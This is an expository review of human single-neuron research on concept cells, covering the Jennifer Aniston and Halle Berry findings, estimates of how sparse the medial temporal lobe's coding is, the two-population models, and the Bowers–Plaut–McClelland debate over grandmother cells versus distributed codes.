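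Rey and colleagues show that poor sorting of impulses can hide very selective neurons. In 16 minutes, one wire in a patient's hippocampus picked up 17,439 impulses. About 4% came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Only 1%, roughly 170 impulses, came from another neuron, which fired about a fifth of them around the time a picture of the Taj Mahal appeared. The researchers could see this response only after sorting the impulses. Poor sorting can also make two cells look like one neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

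A neuron that is silent most of the time might respond to anything the patient knows, so researchers begin with a screening session of about half an hour. They show about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and the patient's own family and friends. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. The patient presses a key to indicate whether the picture contains a person, which keeps them paying attention. The researchers then analyse the recordings and return within a few hours to run further tests on whatever produced a response.

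### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used this method with eight patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They had already found a neuron that responded only to three completely different images of Bill Clinton, and wanted to know whether such cells responded to the person or to some visual detail. They ran 21 testing sessions and showed an average of 89 pictures in each, with three to eight different views of each person or thing that had triggered a response in the screening.

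The researchers counted the impulses between 0.3 and 1 second after each picture appeared and took the median over its six showings. A neuron counted as responding to the picture if this median was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the neuron's average before pictures appeared. The recordings came from 343 single neurons and 650 groups of neurons whose impulses were not separated. Of these 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each of the 132 responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three.

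The most famous of these neurons was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired for all seven, with an average of almost five impulses between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and hardly at all for pictures of other people, animals or buildings. Between pictures it fired about once every 35 seconds. It didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which is evidence against the idea that it simply signalled her presence.

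A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to the words "Halle Berry", which look nothing like her face, so shared visual details cannot explain this response.

In a third patient, a group of neurons whose individual signals had not been separated fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. This suggests that the cells responded to what the patient thought the building was, although the two buildings presumably also look alike, since the patient confused them. The same cells responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

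Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured invariance by how well a neuron's firing separated pictures of one person from all other pictures. Suppose we guess that a picture shows Aniston whenever the response exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more of her pictures but also let in more of the others. We can plot the fraction of her pictures caught against the fraction of other pictures let in, for every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a random picture of her produces a stronger response than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the pictures perfectly. The Aniston neuron scored 1.00 and the Berry neuron 0.99.

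The researchers repeated the calculation with 99 random sets of pictures and called a neuron invariant if the real set scored higher than all 99. Fifty-one of the 132 neurons met this criterion, with a median score of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

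This test slightly inflates scores, because the researchers applied it only to people whose pictures had already produced a response. If a neuron responded by chance to one of three photographs of a person, and its responses to the other two were random, its expected score would be about 0.67 instead of 0.5. That is still far below the typical score of the neurons that passed, so the bias can't explain the main result.

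Quian Quiroga and colleagues also showed patients written names, a harder test, in 18 of the 21 sessions. Only eight neurons, less than 1% of those recorded, responded both to a person or thing and to its name but to no other name. The researchers could test very few of the things a patient knew, so many of the other neurons may have had a preferred person or thing that they did not show. For the same reason, they did not claim that any neuron responded to only one thing.

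### Voices and smells

Quian Quiroga's group next tested whether the same neurons would respond to sound, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, the group recorded more than 750 neurons in seven people, using three pictures of each person or thing and its printed and spoken name. Roy describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written name and to a computer voice saying it. It also fired, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in another patient's entorhinal cortex responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein and to nothing else in the test.

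Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. They come closer than any previously recorded neurons to the original grandmother cell, which was supposed to respond through several senses. The group also found neurons with recently acquired preferences, which responded to the experimenters, whom the patients had first met a day or two earlier.

Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to smell in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*. Seventeen patients sniffed 15 odours, such as orange, banana and fish, and in most sessions they also saw pictures of the matching objects. Of 1,856 neurons recorded in both tasks, 321 fired differently depending on the odour and 185 depending on the picture. Sixty-six were in both groups, about twice as many as expected by chance.

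One neuron in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. Another, in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the nose at an early stage, responded to liquorice in all three forms and also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets. These are individual examples, and 15 odours are a much weaker test of selectivity than 100 pictures. They do show that signals from different senses can converge on one cell for things other than famous faces.

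### Late responses and the memory account

Concept cells respond late, on average about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, according to Rey and colleagues. Neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which sends signals directly to the medial temporal lobe, respond after about 100 milliseconds, and comparable areas in humans are similarly fast. Concept cells therefore probably start firing after other parts of the brain have largely identified the picture.

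The firing of these neurons also depends on what the patient notices or thinks about. When experimenters flashed a picture so briefly that the patient recognised it only some of the time, the neurons fired only when the patient recognised it. Some neurons also fired when patients imagined a picture or recalled a video clip they had watched. In one experiment, patients saw two pictures blended together, and a computer adjusted the blend according to the firing of their neurons, so they could make one picture clearer by thinking about it.

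Quian Quiroga has argued since 2012 that concept cells are building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of events one has experienced. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) develops this account. Suppose someone meets her grandmother in a café. One group of cells represents the grandmother and another the café, and the meeting links the two groups, so that some cells come to respond to both the grandmother and the café. When she later thinks of the café, the linked cells bring the grandmother to mind. The neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain, stores details such as the grandmother's face and the taste of the coffee, and the concept cells only point to the areas that hold them, as an index entry points to a page.

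This account could explain why some neurons respond to odd pairs of things. One neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that such pairs reflect a patient's own experience, since they don't form natural categories. But almost any pair could have a personal history behind it, so examples found afterwards can't test the account very well. A better test is to create the experience and record how the neurons respond.

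Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, used a memory game. Thirteen patients saw pictures in different squares of a three-by-three grid, counted backwards for 15 seconds, and then tried to point to the square where each picture had been. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that patients got about half the locations right. Neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex that responded to a particular picture fired more when it appeared if the patient later remembered its location than if the patient forgot it. In the hippocampus, this difference appeared between about 530 and 800 milliseconds after the picture, later than the first peak of the response. Some parahippocampal neurons responded to particular squares instead, and they also fired more before successful recall.

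The result links the cells to memory formation, but only by correlation. Paying more attention to a picture might both make the neuron fire longer and help the patient remember the picture better.

### Learning a new association

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, looked for neurons whose responses changed as a memory formed. They recorded 613 neurons in 14 patients. For each neuron that responded to a person but not to a landmark, or the other way round, they made a composite picture of the person in front of the landmark. The patients learned which person belonged to which place, usually after two or three trials, and the researchers then showed them the separate pictures again.

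One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 impulses per second for a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, about the same as its background rate. The patient learned the association after seeing the composite picture of the two once. Afterward, the neuron fired at 7.6 impulses per second when the Eiffel Tower was shown by itself. Its average response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so it had not simply become more responsive to everything.

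Fifty-one of the 613 neurons responded to a person or landmark before learning, and 21 of these began to respond to the item newly paired with it, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Of the 562 neurons that responded to nothing before learning, only 12 responded to anything afterwards, fewer than expected from false positives. Learning therefore seems to have widened the preferences of neurons that were already responsive, rather than recruited new ones for each pair.

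A patient who sees the Eiffel Tower might also just think of the relative, which would activate the relative's neurons without any change in what they respond to. Ison and colleagues tried to use timing to distinguish such reminders from direct responses, since reminders should take longer. In eight of the 21 neurons, the response to the new partner was clearly later. In the other 13 it was not significantly later, which the researchers take as a sign that those neurons had changed. But failing to find a delay in a few dozen noisy trials is weaker evidence than finding one, so some of those 13 responses may also have come from reminders.

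Either way, the neurons became worse at identifying one thing. Before learning, a simple classifier could use the firing of these 21 neurons to tell the original picture from its future partner 72% of the time. Afterwards its accuracy fell to 56%, barely better than guessing. A cell that fires for both a relative and the Eiffel Tower is useful for remembering a trip to Paris, but its firing is a poor guide to whether the person is seeing the relative. The cell might still count as local by Page's definition, because the relative still produced the stronger response, at 9.4 impulses per second compared with 7.6 for the tower. The experiment lasted only about half an hour, so it is unknown whether the change lasted a week.

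### What the cells do during sleep

Many researchers think the brain strengthens new memories during sleep by reactivating the neurons involved. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 neurons through the night in 17 patients. In a morning screening, they identified up to 12 pictures that produced responses, then wrote a short illustrated story around them. In the evening, patients learned the story and recalled its contents in order six times.

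Of the 1,415 neurons, 339 responded to at least one of the pictures in the story. The researchers set aside 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective neurons. "Selective" here means only that a neuron responded to one picture out of at most a dozen. Of the selective neurons, 86 also responded to the written name. That share ranged from 12% in the parahippocampal cortex to 32% in the hippocampus and 43% in the amygdala. The researchers showed no names in four of the 40 sessions, so the true shares may be a little higher.

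During recall, the hippocampal and amygdala neurons fired more in the five seconds before the picture they responded to appeared, while the patient was trying to remember it. In the deep, or slow-wave, sleep that followed, pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus tended to fire together more than pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The difference was greatest during ripples, brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity, when the average correlation between two concept cells was 0.18, compared with 0.04 for the other pairs. Many selective neurons also fired within 25 milliseconds of each other, close enough in time to change the strength of a connection between them.

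It is less certain that the story caused this. Only 13 pairs of concept cells contributed to the ripple result, and every concept cell responded to something in the story, so there were no others to compare them with. Niediek and colleagues therefore examined a larger set of selective neurons. Pairs that fired together during recall also tended to fire together in later sleep (correlation 0.20), but the correlation between recall and the period before learning was similar (0.22). Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but it was based on about twice as many pairs. Some of the neurons may have been connected before the patient heard the story.

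The neurons didn't replay the story in order. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, 11 of 28 pairs fired in the same order as their pictures in the story, compared with 14 expected by chance. Rats' place cells, which fire in particular locations, do tend to repeat the order of a route during sleep. Niediek and colleagues suggest that when a rat enters a new place, its brain can assign cells to locations in an order in which they already tend to fire. A human concept cell already represents a certain person or thing before the story begins, so the brain can't reassign it to fit the plot. Twenty-eight pairs are too few to rule out a slight tendency to replay the order, but the result fits the idea that these cells encode the people and things in a memory, while something else encodes their order.

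### What a memory system can reveal about perception

The memory account makes concept cells less relevant to the original question of how people recognise their grandmothers. The best evidence comes from the patient known as H.M., whose surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later attributed to damage beyond the medial temporal lobe. He knew he had once had a birthday party but couldn't say where it was or who came.

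If people needed concept cells to recognise anyone, H.M. should have been unable to recognise many of the people he knew. His case suggests that other parts of the brain can identify familiar things without these cells, but it doesn't show whether those parts use a local or a distributed code.

Damage elsewhere can have nearly the opposite effect. In semantic dementia, people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their memory for events stays relatively intact. The damage is typically in the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobe, where researchers have rarely recorded from single neurons. In other parts of the human neocortex, they have found cells that respond more strongly to faces in general, or to places in general. Finding a neuron for Halle Berry in the hippocampus doesn't show that the anterior temporal lobe has one too.

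The theory of McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly predicts sparse patterns in the hippocampus and overlapping ones in the cortex. Finding very selective neurons in the hippocampus is therefore compatible with the view that the rest of the brain uses distributed codes. It would be more surprising to find them in the areas that recognise a face in the first 100 or 200 milliseconds.

The absence of real patients like Portnoy doesn't rule out grandmother cells either, because it is evidence only against clustered ones. Concept cells are not clustered. Rey and colleagues report that neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things. For example, of two neurons recorded on one wire, one preferred Putin and the other the Taj Mahal.

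## How many concepts one neuron serves, and what the estimates prove

Researchers find concept cells far more often than they would if each concept had only one neuron. If the medial temporal lobe contained a billion neurons, and exactly one stood for each person or thing a patient knows, a given neuron would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a given picture. Testing 100 neurons with 100 pictures would cover 10,000 pairs, so researchers would find a match about once in 100,000 sessions. But in each of the 34 sessions that Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), at least three neurons responded to a picture.

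Duplicate cells explain only part of this. If the billion neurons were divided equally among 20,000 familiar things, each thing would have 50,000 neurons, and a given neuron would have a one-in-20,000 chance of responding to a given picture. An average session in the data had 42 neurons and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 neuron-picture pairs, so roughly one session in five should have produced a response. But an average of 16.4 pictures per session activated at least one neuron, about 90 times as many as expected. The obvious explanation is that each neuron responds to many things.

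### Estimating the fraction

Waydo and colleagues treated each neuron as either on or off for each picture. They defined *a* as the fraction of all the things a patient knows that turn the neuron on. If researchers show S pictures of different things, the probability that the neuron responds to exactly s of them is

P(s | a) = C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S.

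The researchers know s and want to infer *a*. Bayes' rule lets them do this by weighting each possible value of *a* by how well it predicts the result. Waydo and colleagues started by assuming that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which gives

p(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

For a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100, this curve peaks at 1%, but the middle 95% of the probability runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. If the patient knows 20,000 things, the neuron might respond to 50 of them or to 1,000. Even for a neuron that does not respond to any of the 100 pictures, the average estimate is about 1%, because the starting assumption gives little weight to very small fractions.

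Forty neurons that all fail to respond to the same 100 pictures are much better evidence of a small fraction than one such neuron. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the neurons in each session, using the number that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that activated them. This produced a curve for each of the 34 sessions, which they then averaged. The data came from 1,425 neurons in 11 patients.

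The criterion from the 2005 recordings required a response five standard deviations above the baseline. With this criterion, the average curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. Lowering the criterion to three standard deviations raised the mean to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

For on-off neurons, *a* is both the fraction of neurons that respond to a given thing and the average fraction of things that a neuron responds to. If *a* is 0.5%, a familiar face activates about 5 million of the billion neurons, and each neuron responds to about 100 of the 20,000 things. Waydo and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 things per neuron, based on the psychologist Irving Biederman's estimate that adults recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects.

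### What could bias the estimate

Waydo and colleagues thought the true fraction was probably lower. An electrode in the hippocampus may have more than 100 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five, because the rest fire too rarely. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, which may activate more neurons than less familiar things do. On the other hand, some of the unresponsive neurons might do a different job and not belong in the calculation. Leaving out half of them raised the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%.

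The number of things each neuron responds to also depends on what the neurons do. Waydo and colleagues considered the possibility that the neurons signal that something is familiar or recent, in a memory system that holds perhaps a few hundred things at a time. A neuron that responds to 0.5% of 200 things responds to one of them. The same recordings are therefore compatible with 100 things per neuron or with one, depending on how many things the system holds at the time.

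A more serious problem is the assumption that all neurons have the same *a*. If *a* were 0.54% for every neuron, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive neurons, and 17.9 pictures should have activated at least one of them. The actual averages were 7.9 neurons and 16.4 pictures. The model gets the number of pictures about right but predicts about twice as many responsive neurons as there were. So some neurons must respond to more pictures than the model predicts, and many others to fewer.

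### Two populations of neurons

In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists Collins and Jin (2006) argued that the input to a grandmother cell must use a distributed code, because a brain has to be able to represent any face it might see, including strangers' faces. If the brain uses a local code, researchers should therefore find some neurons that respond fairly often and many that almost never respond.

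Collins and Jin also argued that a local code needn't waste neurons. They estimated that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores about one usable bit, and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. What a person remembers about her grandmother, including her face, name and life story, might come to 10,000 bits. Any code needs about one neuron's worth of synapses to store that much, so reserving a neuron for the grandmother takes few extra synapses. This weakens the argument that distributed codes have greater capacity, at least for rich memories. A memory of only a few hundred bits would still leave most of a separate neuron's synapses unused.

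Collins and Jin then looked for the two populations in the 2005 data, which they took to cover about 2,000 neurons and 94 pictures per session. By their count, 81 neurons or groups responded to two or more pictures, 4.1 on average. A population of neurons that each respond to about 4% of pictures would produce this result, along with about eight neurons that respond to exactly one picture. Collins and Jin counted 51 of those, and attributed the 43 extra to a second, much larger population whose neurons each responded to only about one picture in 4,400.

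Next they allowed for neurons that were within range of the electrodes but never fired, estimating that there were about 30 neurons in range for each one detected. If the undetected neurons belong to the second population, neurons in that population respond to roughly one thing in 100,000, which might be few enough for each to stand for a single thing.

The figure of 51 in this argument appears to be a mistake. In the 2005 study, 51 was the number of neurons that passed the invariance test, not the number that responded to a single picture.

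In 2008, Florian Mormann and colleagues published better data, showing how many neurons responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) fitted both models to these counts. The table compares the hippocampal counts, for which patients saw about 97 pictures, with those calculated from the fitted values.

| Pictures a neuron responded to | Neurons observed | One population | Two populations |
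|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

In the one-population model, every neuron responds to 0.26% of pictures, which predicts far too many neurons with one response and almost none with three or more. In the two-population model, 6% of the neurons respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% respond to 0.1%. This model fits the data well in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. When Magyar and Collins allowed for groups of neurons that the software had counted as one, the less responsive population grew to 96% of the neurons and its response rate fell to 0.06%.

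These results are strong evidence that neurons differ greatly in how often they respond, but the two populations are not necessarily two types of cell. Magyar and Collins suggest that a neuron that hardly responds to pictures of famous people might respond more often to musical tunes. The data also provide only an average for the nearly silent majority, which could include neurons with different response rates. Chance also matters at such low rates, because if random firing passed the criterion once in every 2,000 tests, it would account for half of the responses at a rate of 0.1%.

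### Why nearly silent neurons are easy to miss

Experimenters usually study the neurons that respond to something, which gives a misleading picture of the rest. In the two-population model of the hippocampus, 6% of the neurons produce about 60% of all responses. A researcher who examined only neurons with two or more responses would miss almost all of the other 94%.

The bias gets worse when there are fewer pictures. Collins and Jin applied their model to an earlier study of monkeys, which had used 20 faces and found 14 responsive neurons. The model predicted that only about two of the 14 would be grandmother cells, even if the vast majority of neurons were. The earlier study had reported two very selective neurons, though Collins and Jin admit that the exact match is luck. We can therefore infer little about the neurons that didn't respond from the study's finding that most responsive neurons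 used a distributed code.

Collins and Jin calculate that in a larger test, with 500 pictures, neurons in the distributed population would respond to about 20 each, while nearly all the others would respond to one or none. Finding a clear gap between the two groups would be much better evidence than a curve fitted to a few small counts.

The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe also thinks that researchers find selective cells too often for them to be simple grandmother cells. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, he suggests that the cortical areas that send signals to the hippocampus might contain both highly distributed and highly local codes. In that case, the grandmother cells might be one stage earlier than the neurons researchers have recorded. He also describes how neurons could become selective for things a person encounters often, if changes in their connections depend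 on the precise timing of impulses. If people have more neurons for the things they know best, as Collins and Jin suggest, pictures of relatives and favourite actors would produce more matches than pictures of other familiar things.

Thorpe proposes that once a neuron becomes very selective, its spontaneous firing may drop almost to zero, so that it can keep a memory for decades without being reactivated. An electrode would miss such a neuron unless the patient saw or thought of the thing it responds to. This could explain why some neurons go undetected, but the electrode could also have damaged them, or they may have no role in memory.

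### From a fraction to a number of things

To get from a response rate to a number of things per neuron, one also has to know how many things the brain stores and how many are active at once. Magyar and Collins give the relation as

fraction of things that activate a neuron = (things active at once × things per neuron) / total things stored

The number active at once matters because a photograph of Jennifer Aniston might also bring to mind *Friends* or another member of its cast. If only one thing is active at a time, the estimates imply the following numbers of things per neuron:

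| Fraction of things that activate a neuron | 20,000 things stored | 1 million things stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54% (Waydo and colleagues' mean) | 108 | 5,400 |
| 0.06% (Magyar and Collins's majority) | 12 | 600 |
| 0.002% (the same, if 29 out of 30 neurons go undetected) | 0.4 | 20 |

Magyar and Collins favour a total of hundreds of thousands or millions of stored things, because people can remember thousands of pictures they saw on a single day. They conclude that even the nearly silent neurons respond too often for a strictly local code. Eight years earlier, Collins and Jin had reached a conclusion more favourable to such a code, using a smaller number of stored things and a larger correction for undetected neurons. Neither number came from the recordings of selective cells.

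*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* compared neurons' responses with patients' ratings of how closely pictures were associated. When a neuron responded to more than one person or thing, they tended to be associated, and the responses matched the patient's own ratings better than associations measured from the web. Visual similarity and general familiarity did not explain the result.

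This makes it less likely that a neuron's preferences are a random selection of 12 or 100 things. They might all be parts of one memory. Collins and Jin had already suggested that some of these neurons could be grandmother cells for events, so that a neuron for a particular dinner might respond to several of the guests. But a distributed code in which related things share neurons would also produce this pattern, so the association result is consistent with both explanations.

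### The exchange between Bowers and his critics

Zimmer (2009) reported in *Discover* that most researchers considered grandmother cells as fictional as Lettvin's surgeon. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thought they had given up on the idea too soon. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that selective neurons in humans and other animals were evidence against PDP theories.

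Bowers thought these theories were committed to dense codes, in which many units are active at once and each responds to unrelated things. If their models learned sparse or local codes, this "would amount to a falsification of this theoretical assumption". For Bowers, the important question was whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, not whether it responds to more than one.

Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They thought the phrase made the most sense as a claim about where knowledge is stored, and recordings of activity are weak evidence about that.

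They also rejected the claim that PDP theories require dense codes. Their models learn whatever code suits the task, so the number of active units and the similarity of the things that activate each unit can both vary. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has been falsified. But if the theory allows any density, finding a distributed code in the brain does little to confirm it, and the selective neurons still need an explanation.

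Plaut and McClelland's strongest argument was that a monkey study Bowers had cited tested too few faces to show that a neuron stood for only one. In that study, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces, weakly to another, and not at all to the other 25. A localist would say that the other 849 neurons represented faces the monkey had not been shown, but the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

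Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that the estimate counts different things, not different pictures of one thing. A neuron that responds to 0.2% of things could respond to only one if there were at most 500 things in total. They considered 500 far too few. That is right if the neurons cover everything a person knows, but less clearly so if they belong to a memory system that tracks only a few hundred current things, a possibility Waydo and colleagues had allowed.

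Plaut and McClelland judge a neural code by whether similar things produce similar patterns across the population, even if single neurons are hard to interpret. Reber, Bausch and colleagues later found evidence of such patterns in the human medial temporal lobe (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 2019). They recorded 4,917 neurons in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the population's responses to some members of a category could recognise the category from responses to other members. Selective neurons and meaningful population patterns can therefore exist in the same region, as we would expect from a sparse distributed code.

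In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued that local and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure sparseness instead. They also thought the brain might use distributed codes in primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas.

Measuring sparseness avoids an argument about labels, but a single value can hide the difference between a few responsive neurons and many nearly silent ones. Different measures can also give very different answers. Rolls and Treves reported an average of 0.34 for certain neurons in the macaque hippocampus, which need not conflict with the figure of 0.54% in humans because their measure uses graded firing rates. Magyar and Collins show that when strong responses are rare enough, this measure depends almost entirely on the weak ones. If the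 weak responses have a standard deviation 1.4 times their mean, the measure comes out at about 0.34, even if the neuron responds strongly to only one thing in 100,000.

Bowers replied in 2010 that weak responses below the threshold for recognition don't count, which could reduce the estimate of 100 things per neuron. As few as two impulses could meet the researchers' criterion for a response if the neuron was usually silent, so a neuron that fired ten impulses for a grandmother and three for a great-aunt might count as responding to both. But this would support Bowers's view only if most of the 100 responses were weak, and the on-off analysis cannot show whether they were.

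The journal *Language, Cognition and Neuroscience* published a special issue on the dispute in 2017. In its introduction, *Grandmother cells and localist representations*, Bowers complained that most neuroscientists still rejected grandmother cells out of hand, partly because of conceptual confusion. But even sympathetic contributors disagreed about the definition. Max Coltheart argued that a grandmother cell must respond to one specific person or object, so a cell for tulips in general wouldn't qualify. Bowers thinks neurons can be selective at different levels, for hands in general or for one actress. Bowers, Martin and Gale later repeated, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, that the question is how people identify familiar things.

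Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, called much of the argument over definitions hair-splitting. They accepted that grandmother cells might exist but doubted that they did anything. Such cells might send no useful signals, or they might send signals alongside a larger distributed population that could produce the same behaviour without them. Losing the cells would abolish recognition only if nearly all the information had to pass through them.

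Their main evidence was the monkey study in which a computer could tell trees from other things just as well without the 57 finely tuned neurons among the 219 recorded. Leaving out 49 neurons with broader tuning instead made the results much worse. But none of the 57 responded to every picture in its preferred category, so the result is weak evidence about what a true grandmother cell would contribute.

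### Which disagreements are about data

If researchers could record every neuron in a person's medial temporal lobe while showing the person everything they knew, they would learn how many things activate each neuron, how strongly, and whether those things are related. This would settle the disagreement between Waydo and colleagues and Collins and Jin, and show whether the undetected neurons ever respond to anything. It would also test Bowers's suggestion that each neuron responds much more strongly to one thing than to any other.

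Some disagreements about grandmother cells and distributed codes are about definitions, so complete recordings would not settle them. They include whether a cell for tulips in general counts as a grandmother cell, whether a cell for a remembered dinner does, and whether PDP theories were ever committed to dense codes. Much of the argument over whether a very sparse code is local is also about definitions, since the two sides can agree on every firing rate and still call the code by different names.

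Page's definition first requires that, for each familiar face, some neuron responds more to that face than to any other. With a billion neurons and only 20,000 things, this would almost certainly be true even in a distributed code. Every neuron has to respond most to something, and if the preferences were random, about 50,000 neurons would respond most to each thing. The second requirement, that the neuron's maximal response indicates the face is present, therefore has to distinguish the two hypotheses. Recordings could show whether it holds if it means only that a researcher could identify the face from the neuron's firing, but they are not enough if it means that the brain uses the firing in this way.

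Barwich objects that showing grandmother cells are possible is too weak a reason to revive the idea. That seems a fair criticism of the argument from recordings, because the estimates are consistent with a local code only under particular assumptions about how many things people store and what the undetected neurons do.

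## Whether concept cells are graded, driven by visual features or changed by context

The estimates of how many things a concept cell responds to treat each response as either present or absent. They don't show how strongly the cell responds to each thing, whether it responds to the thing's meaning or its appearance, or whether context changes the response. Researchers have since tested all three, and have also recorded from patients watching a whole film instead of single pictures.

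### Telling one picture from another

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that prefer a certain object usually fire at different rates for different views of it, so a researcher can tell from the rate which view was shown. The 2005 recordings couldn't show whether concept cells do the same, because each picture was shown only six times, which is too few to compare such noisy responses.

In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented each stimulus 30 times. Six patients saw three pictures of each person or thing, read its name and heard a computer voice say it. Of 450 recorded neurons, 35 responded to at least one person or thing, giving 47 pairings of a neuron with a person or thing it responded to. The researchers then took pairs of stimuli for the same person that had both produced a response, shuffled the trials between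 the two many times, and checked whether the real difference in firing was larger than almost all the shuffled differences.

| Pair of stimuli for one person or thing | Pairs that differed in strength | Pairs that differed in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Responses to most pairs of pictures were therefore indistinguishable. A classifier performed above chance at identifying which of a neuron's preferred pictures had been shown for only seven of the 35 neurons, but it could distinguish preferred people or things from others for 33 of them. Rey and colleagues call this a nearly binary code, in which a neuron responds fully or not at all. Responses to a name and a picture differed more often than responses to two pictures, partly because the neurons responded later to names.

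This kind of test can miss real differences. One hippocampal neuron fired at an average of 14.2 impulses per second for the actor Jackie Chan, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If trials with each picture varied that much, the difference between two 30-trial averages would have a standard error of about 1.5. A true difference of 3 impulses per second would then reach significance only about half the time. The neuron's rate rose only 10.5 impulses per second above its baseline, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference for one picture.

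Rey and colleagues also looked at older recordings of neurons that had responded to two different people or things. The strength of the response differed significantly in only 14% of these pairs. This counts against Bowers's suggestion that each neuron responds much more strongly to one thing than to any other, since a large difference should usually have been detectable. But the comparison included only pictures that had passed the criterion for a response, so it left out weaker responses.

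### Mapping the edges of a response

The 2020 experiment was unlikely to find weak responses to related people or things. The sessions with its two main example neurons used 20 stimuli, enough for only four people or things. If a cell responded fully to a grandmother and weakly to a few of her relatives, the researchers would have seen the weak responses only if the stimuli included those relatives.

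In *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Karkowski and colleagues (2025) used software that analysed the firing during the recording and chose new pictures according to how close in meaning they were to those that had already produced a response. If a neuron responded to a strawberry, for example, the next pictures might show a raspberry, a cake and a spoon.

The responses were graded and followed what the researchers call semantic tuning curves, which are based on similarity of meaning rather than a physical property like orientation. The curves varied in width and steepness, and were steepest in the hippocampus. Neurons in different regions also favoured different categories, such as food in the amygdala. The best model of the population as a whole placed each concept at a point in a continuous space, with related concepts close together. It did better than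 models based on separate categories or on networks of linked concepts. This agrees with the earlier finding by Reber and colleagues that members of a category produce similar population patterns.

A neuron can be both invariant, firing equally for different pictures of one person, and graded, firing at different rates for different people. Suppose a neuron fires at 12 impulses per second for the grandmother, 7 for her sister, 3 for a neighbour of the same age and 1 for the postman. It could still fire at 12 for every photograph of the grandmother, whatever she is wearing, because all the photographs have the same meaning. If a graded neuron's rate fell steeply as people became less similar to the person who excites it most, it would look binary in an experiment with four unrelated people, since each would probably evoke either its peak rate or a rate near its minimum.

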